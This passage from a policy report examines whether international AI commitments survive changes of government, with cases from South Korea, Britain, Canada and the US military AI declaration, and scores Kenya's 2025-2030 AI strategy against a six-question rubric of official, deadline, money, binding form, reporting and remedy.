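Bradley and colleagues' collection has large gaps. The Defense Department identified 6,000 documents in response to their lawsuit but had released only several hundred. Older agreements may also be harder to find online, which would exaggerate the growth, although nearly all the officials they interviewed confirmed the trend. The researchers didn't measure how long the agreements lasted or how often governments kept them. They found that 65% of the more formal agreements have a clause on ending or leaving them,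 which suggests that officials expect their partners to take the agreements seriously.

### Four AI policies after a change of leader

South Korea chose the strongest form of the four. Its AI Basic Act directs the government to support international cooperation on AI, provides a legal basis for its AI safety institute, and requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a representative in the country. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol, with 260 of the 264 members present voting in favour. Lee Jae-myung, from the opposing party, won the presidency in June 2025, and the Act still took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, though the government postponed fines for at least a year.

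That is a good result, but it doesn't prove much about statutes. Lee's party already had a majority in the Assembly when the Act passed, and it had voted for the law he inherited as president.

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government promised at Bletchley to test frontier models and share what it learned, and it also announced the £80 million aid programme. It did this through political commitments and spending decisions. Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the AI Safety Institute, which has since been renamed and has remained in place through another change of prime minister. No statute created the institute, but it still coordinates the international network. Labour had also promised a law on the most powerful models but hadn't introduced one by the end of 2025.

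Britain's unfunded promises were the first to fail. In August 2024, the new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying the Conservatives had announced them without a budget. It revived the Edinburgh project in June 2025 with up to £750 million. Foreign researchers who had planned to work with British teams on that machine would have had to wait about ten months to learn whether it would go ahead.

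In Canada, Justin Trudeau's government introduced an AI bill in June 2022 and told other countries that it would fit with international rules. The bill was still before Parliament in January 2025, when Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended the session, which killed it. Mark Carney, from the same party, took over in March, and his AI minister said the government wouldn't bring the bill back in its old form. Canada's AI safety institute, which had C$50 million over five years from the 2024 budget, survived and still takes part in the network. Canada also signed the Council of Europe convention in February 2025 but hadn't ratified it by late October 2026.

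The fourth case is the American declaration on responsible military use of AI, which Biden's State Department launched at The Hague in February 2023. The declaration is a political commitment in which endorsing countries agree, for example, to use military AI lawfully, to test it throughout its life, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In March 2024, officials from the endorsing countries met in Maryland, and Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal agreed to help lead working groups.

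Trump doesn't appear to have withdrawn from the declaration, so the text and its endorsements remain. But the diplomacy around it has faded, and there seem to be no reports of a later full meeting. At a separate summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a new set of principles. The United States did not, although it had endorsed the documents from the series' two earlier summits.

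Legal form doesn't reliably predict which of these promises lasted. South Korea's statute survived, but so did two institutes that had no statute, while Canada's attempt to pass one failed. Successor governments also matter. Lee, Labour and Carney all broadly agreed with the work they inherited, and only the military declaration faced a government with a very different view. It survived on paper because nobody needed to cancel it.

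### What durable forms cost

The first drawback of binding law is that it takes longer to make. Governments wrote the Bletchley Declaration within months, whereas Canada's bill failed after two and a half years and the Council of Europe convention still isn't in force more than two years after it opened for signature. A government near the end of its term may only have time to make a weak promise.

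Governments may also promise less when they can't easily leave. Koremenos compares the 1965 UN convention on racial discrimination, which has no end date, with a series of coffee agreements that each lasted only a few years. In her view, the United States committed itself more deeply in the coffee agreements, because they required it to enforce export quotas, contrary to its usual free-market principles. Only the racial discrimination convention is still on the State Department's list.

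Durable texts are also hard to correct. A 2023 treaty covering only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power would have missed smaller models that developers improved through distillation. Every party might have had to approve an amendment to include them. South Korea's legislators avoided part of this problem by leaving the computing threshold to a government decree, which ministers can change without a new law. The EU, however, had to amend the AI Act itself to delay its duties for high-risk AI systems.

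Supporters of quick, flexible forms can reasonably argue that nobody knows which AI rules will make sense in five years. Opponents argue that partners won't hire testers, share secrets or change their own laws for a promise that may disappear after the next election. Each side is right about different parts of an agreement. A duty to protect another country's secrets should hardly change as models improve, but a list of dangerous abilities to test for might be out of date within months.

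American agencies already divide agreements this way. According to Bradley and colleagues, the Defense Department uses a binding agreement for matters such as liability and property rights, then adds non-binding documents for particular projects. Two AI safety institutes could similarly make the rules on secrecy and costs binding and put the test methods in an annex that their technical staff can rewrite.

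### Making a promise harder to drop

The evidence for review dates is among the strongest. The 1962 coffee agreement set export quotas for a limited period because Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while African producers expected to expand. Governments renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. Koremenos argues that cooperation lasted because no country had to accept the same terms forever. But governments that share AI test results may not have the strong economic reasons to renegotiate that coffee producers and buyers had.

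An agreement with a review date should also say what happens if neither government acts. If it expires by default, a later government that opposes it can end it by doing nothing, whereas if it continues by default, that government has to decide to leave and defend the decision. Continuing by default is usually better for a warning channel, which both sides need every day. Expiry may suit restrictions on technology that could soon be obsolete. Drafters should avoid a review date in the first months of a new government, when few senior officials are in place.

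Multi-year funding has a mixed record. The Canadian institute had five years of funding and outlasted Trudeau, while Britain's unfunded computing projects stopped within weeks of the election. But in July 2025 the American Congress cancelled about $8 billion of foreign aid that it had already approved. Multi-year funding protects a programme better from neglect than from a legislative majority that wants to end it. The money is more secure once a government has paid it to a partner abroad, though legislators may dislike giving up control so early.

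A shared secretariat, a permanent office that several governments run or fund, can keep work going when one of them loses interest, as Britain's coordination has done for the institute network. The military declaration had volunteer leaders for its working groups but no permanent office, and its meetings seem to have stopped. Two cases can't show that a permanent office made the difference, especially since military AI is the more sensitive subject. But the endorsing countries could probably have kept meeting if one of them had taken over the invitations and records.

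Cross-party sponsors help because the next government may include people who voted for the promise. South Korea's Act is the clearest AI example. Thrower's finding about orders made under conflict also supports this, although it depends on which factors the analysis includes. Winning the other party's votes usually means weakening the text, so a sponsor should decide beforehand which clauses to keep even if that means losing the vote.

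A promise may also last if it creates supporters who want to keep it. *Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a mathematical model, rather than evidence from actual orders, to show how a president acting alone can help a weak group and gradually soften opposition to its demands. The argument works less well for promises abroad, because foreign beneficiaries can't vote in US elections. A government could have foreign and domestic institutions share a grant, such as a Kenyan university and one in Ohio. At least one senator would then have a reason to object if a later government tried to cancel the programme.

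## Checking a policy against its promises

Even a promise in a durable legal form is worth little if nobody has to keep it. Researchers have compared the wording of many national AI strategies and looked for evidence that governments acted on them. A reader can also check the promises in a single policy one by one.

### What 74 strategies have in common

Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched 205 states and found that 95 had published an AI strategy by the end of 2025. They left out strategies they couldn't obtain or that weren't in English, and analysed 74 national documents, including those of the United States, China, India, Britain and Kenya. The documents come from fewer than 74 countries because they counted updated strategies separately. The language rule excluded Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay,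 among others, so the results are a weak guide to Spanish-speaking Latin America.

The researchers first read the strategies to draw up a list of codes for goals, approaches and principles. They then read every strategy again, copied the sentences that matched each code into a spreadsheet, and recorded a 1 for each code that was present and a 0 for each that wasn't. Spain's 2024 strategy, for example, got a 1 on the code for increasing the number of highly skilled AI workers because it mentioned new university courses and training grants.

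| Element | Strategies, out of 74 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 | 92% |
| Building national capacity | 61 | 82% |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 | 80% |
| Diversity and inclusion, as a principle | Fewer than 35 | Under half |
| Public consultation | Fewer than 30 | Under 41% |
| Human rights, as a goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security, as a goal | 15 | 20% |

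Faveri and Bhasin have codes for international cooperation under goals, approaches and principles, but they give the counts only in charts and don't discuss whether countries agree on it. Even exact counts would be of limited use, because each code is scored only 1 or 0, so a sentence welcoming foreign partners counts as much as a funded agreement with a named country.

The figure of 23 for human rights is probably too low, because strategies that uphold rights as a principle have a separate code. A government that treats rights as a limit on AI, rather than a purpose of its strategy, may not be counted. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language without making specific commitments. The gap between 68 and 23 is consistent with ethics washing but doesn't prove it, because a country may protect people through other laws. Kenya, for instance, has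 a 2019 data protection act that covers automated decisions.

The researchers also compared national strategies with three regional ones. African strategies closely matched the African Union's on growth, social benefit, ethical use and data protection. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with few AI policy staff borrowed from the continental text. Borrowing can't fully explain the match, because Mauritius published its strategy in 2018, six years before the African Union published its own.

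European Union members largely agreed with the European Commission on economic aims and regulation. They paid less attention to diversity and inclusion than the Commission did, but more often named human rights and national security as goals. The Nordic and Baltic countries shared broad values such as ethics and democracy, but differed more on how to act on them.

### Letting a computer read the strategies

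Reading 74 documents twice takes a long time, and governments keep updating them. A project led by J. P. Singh and Amarda Shehu at George Mason University uses machine learning to compare the AI strategies of more than 70 countries.

Researchers often use topic modelling for this kind of work. A program finds words that tend to appear together, such as "privacy", "consent" and "data", and estimates how much of each document each group of words takes up. Researchers then read samples and name each group. The program applies the same rule to every country, and it can measure how much space a subject gets as well as whether it appears. But it is poor at identifying what a government has promised, because a paragraph warning against dependence on foreign partners may use much the same words as one offering to work with them.

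Both kinds of study can show only what the drafters intended, or what they wanted readers to think they intended. To find out whether anyone carried out the plan, a researcher has to look outside the document.

### An index that looks for action

The Global Index on Responsible AI is an attempt to check policies against their promises. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, released the second edition in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. It hired a local expert in each of 135 countries to collect evidence on laws and policies, whether governments were carrying them out, and the work of civil society. The evidence covers November 2023 to September 2025.

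Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports an average country score of about 35 out of 100, with averages of 55 in the Global North and 27 in the Global South. Where a country had an active policy on a subject, experts found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases overall and 45% in the Global South. Most of the growth in the Global South since the first edition was in policies without legal force.

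The figures on rights are worse than the number of published strategies suggests. The experts found credible evidence that governments in 35 countries had misused AI. Only 18% of countries require the government to disclose the algorithmic systems it uses. Fifty-five countries have a policy on children's rights in AI, but only 27 of those show any sign of carrying it out.

African governments had implemented about 66% of their policies on labour and skills but only 20% of those on ethics and sustainability. Training courses are easier to set up than a regulator, and donors may be more willing to pay for them.

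The index has much less on cooperation between countries. According to IDRC's *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections*, the first edition, in 2024, described international cooperation as a cornerstone of responsible AI. The second edition groups its indicators under public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion and diversity, labour and skills, and trust and safety, so a country could break every international promise it made and lose few points.

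An index also depends on what its experts can see. A government that hides its surveillance may look better than one whose newspapers expose it, so the count of 35 countries is a minimum. Each country had one expert, so some of the difference between two neighbours may come from how strict each expert was.

The experts' sponsors can matter too. Canada's IDRC and the British foreign ministry helped pay for the index, and Kenya's government thanks both for supporting its AI strategy. EWMI, which works on the index, says in *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)* that the first edition informed Kenya's policy. Kenya scored 39.53, third in Africa after Nigeria and Egypt. Drafters who know an index's questions can write a policy that answers them, though this is no sign of misconduct.

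Other indices have quite different leaders. Norway came first in the South African index, where China scored 43.58 and the United States 53.34. Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) describes an index that a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published nine days after the South African one. It put the United States first and China second. South Korea was among the five leaders in CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), which covers 80 countries, but scored only 47.69 in the South African index.

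Levy Yeyati (2025) argues that AI "readiness" indices reward formal strategies and patents but overlook informal economies and governments that adapt well, which hurts Latin America in particular. The South African index seems less prone to this, since Brazil and Chile both outscored the United States and Canada. Readers should still check what an index counts before quoting a country's rank.

### Six questions for each promise

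A reader can find out which of a country's promises are weak by asking the same six questions about each international commitment and scoring each answer 0, 1 or 2. The country's average score doesn't show this.

| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a named official? | Nobody | A ministry or agency | A particular office or post |
| Is there a deadline? | None | A date for a related target | A date for this commitment |
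| Is there money? | None | A source but no amount | An amount |
| Does the legal form bind? | No legal force | It binds officials only, or needs a future law | A law or treaty in force |
| Is there a public report? | None | An indicator, but no duty to publish | A duty to publish |
| Is there a remedy for people affected? | None | A planned complaints route | A working complaints route |

Each commitment can score up to 12. For consistency, only details that the policy attaches to the commitment, or to the objective it comes under, should count. The fourth question is whether the promise binds anyone today, not how hard it would be for a later government to undo.

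The instruction in Biden's 2023 order to publish a development playbook, for example, scores 7 out of 12. It named the Secretary of State and the head of USAID (2), set a date (2) and required publication (2). It bound officials but gave nobody else a right to enforce it (1), and it came without money or a remedy (0 for each). The score is fairly good because outsiders could check whether the duty had been met.

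### Kenya's strategy, line by line

Most of the policies in earlier sections come from governments that supply AI, money or rules to others, but the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) comes from a country that mainly receives them. Germany and the European Union paid for the work, and a German programme gave technical advice throughout, according to BMZ's *Poised to be an AI powerhouse*. Kenyans whom the drafters interviewed complained that donors coordinated poorly and that large technology companies had too much influence.

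Five of the strategy's projects promise work with other governments or with institutions abroad.

| Commitment | Official | Deadline | Money | Binding form | Public report | Remedy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6.1 Partnerships with countries and technology companies on AI infrastructure | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4.3.3 Links with research centres to widen access to postgraduate study | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
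| 5.3.2 Matching data, tax and cybersecurity laws across East Africa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5.4.1 An AI diplomacy programme | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5.4.2 Regional and international cooperation on knowledge and standards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All five | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 7 |

The total is 7 out of a possible 60, or about 12%.

The strategy's tables list objectives, projects, outcomes and indicators, but have no column for the agency in charge, so nobody outside the government could tell whom to ask about the diplomacy programme.

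The infrastructure partnerships get 1 point for having a deadline because their objective has a target of two public-private projects in five years. The other four have no date of their own.

*Money.* The drafters propose a national innovation fund for AI development, but set nothing aside for diplomacy, regional talks or study abroad.

*Binding form.* Kenya's strategy isn't legally binding, as the law firm blog Inside Privacy notes in *Kenya's AI Strategy 2025-2030*. The East African project gets 1 point because governments can align their laws only by passing or amending legislation.

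Every commitment in Kenya's policy has an indicator, but some indicators measure the wrong thing. The one for links with research centres is the number of AI specialists employed in Kenya, which could rise without any students going abroad. The one for the diplomacy programme is the number of "value-adding" partnerships, but it doesn't specify who decides which partnerships add value. The policy also promises a framework for tracking progress but gives no date for publishing the results.

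*Remedy.* Elsewhere in the strategy, the government plans a way for citizens to report AI-related concerns, perhaps through the ombudsman. The strategy doesn't link this plan to any of the foreign partnerships, so a farmer harmed by a system from abroad can't tell whether the plan would cover their case.

Kenya's domestic promises are often firmer than those involving foreign partners. They include three AI-capable data centres within five years, training for at least 1,000 investors and online resources for 500 start-ups. A government receiving foreign support can reasonably be vaguer about its partners, because it doesn't control their budgets. Kenya's strategy lists USAID among the investors who "must be involved", and Kenya published it in the same month that the US government announced the end of most of USAID's programmes.

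Kenya could still be specific about its own part of the work. For example, the diplomacy line could require the Principal Secretary for ICT to publish, by 30 June each year, a list of every AI agreement with a foreign government or company, and give the office a budget of 20 million shillings. None of this would depend on a donor. The line would then score 2 points each for the official, the deadline, the money and the public report, for a total of 8 instead of 1.

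### How a second reader might score it

A more generous reader could reasonably accept details that apply to the whole strategy. That reader could count the ministry that issued it as the body responsible for all five commitments, the strategy's 2030 end date as the deadline for the four that lack one, and the planned complaints route as covering all five.

- Score above: 7
- Ministry as the responsible body: 5 × 1 = 5
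- End date of 2030: 4 × 1 = 4
- General complaints route: 5 × 1 = 5
- Generous total: 7 + 5 + 4 + 5 = 21 out of 60

A stricter reader would give no credit for an indicator that nobody has to publish, which removes 5 points. The same reader might object that two public-private projects aren't a deadline for partnerships with other countries, which removes another and leaves 1 out of 60.

Kenya's total could be anywhere from 1 to 21, which is too wide a range to rank it against a country that scores 15. But even the generous reader's total is well below half the maximum, and both readers would find the same gap in the money column. Two people should score a policy separately and compare their reasons before publishing a number. They should also agree on which lines to include, since one might add the strategy's plan to review work visas for foreign AI specialists.

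Some readers will care about qualities that aren't scored under the six questions. University of Cape Town's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) counts three of them among the strategy's "hits": its bold vision, guiding principles and public consultation. A policy that Kenyans helped to write may have a better chance of surviving a change of minister.

### Why a high score doesn't make a policy wise

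A foolish promise can pass, because the questions test only whether a reader can hold a government to it. Kenya's strategy includes a national factory for AI chips within five years. The factory beats the diplomacy programme on the second question because it has a clear deadline and anyone could see whether it was built. But advanced chip factories can cost more than $10 billion, and Kenya would probably do better to buy chips and spend the money on electricity or training. A government could likewise score 12 for a well-funded law that cut off cooperation with a neighbour.

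A high score doesn't guarantee results either. Biden's officials published the playbook on time, and it has had no visible use since USAID closed.

A country can also do real work in an area where its policy scores poorly. The line on international cooperation in Kenya's strategy gets 1 point out of 12, but within months of publishing the strategy, Kenya was writing fraud tasks for the institute network's third joint test. Kenya had joined that network before the strategy came out, so its testers would probably have done the work without it.
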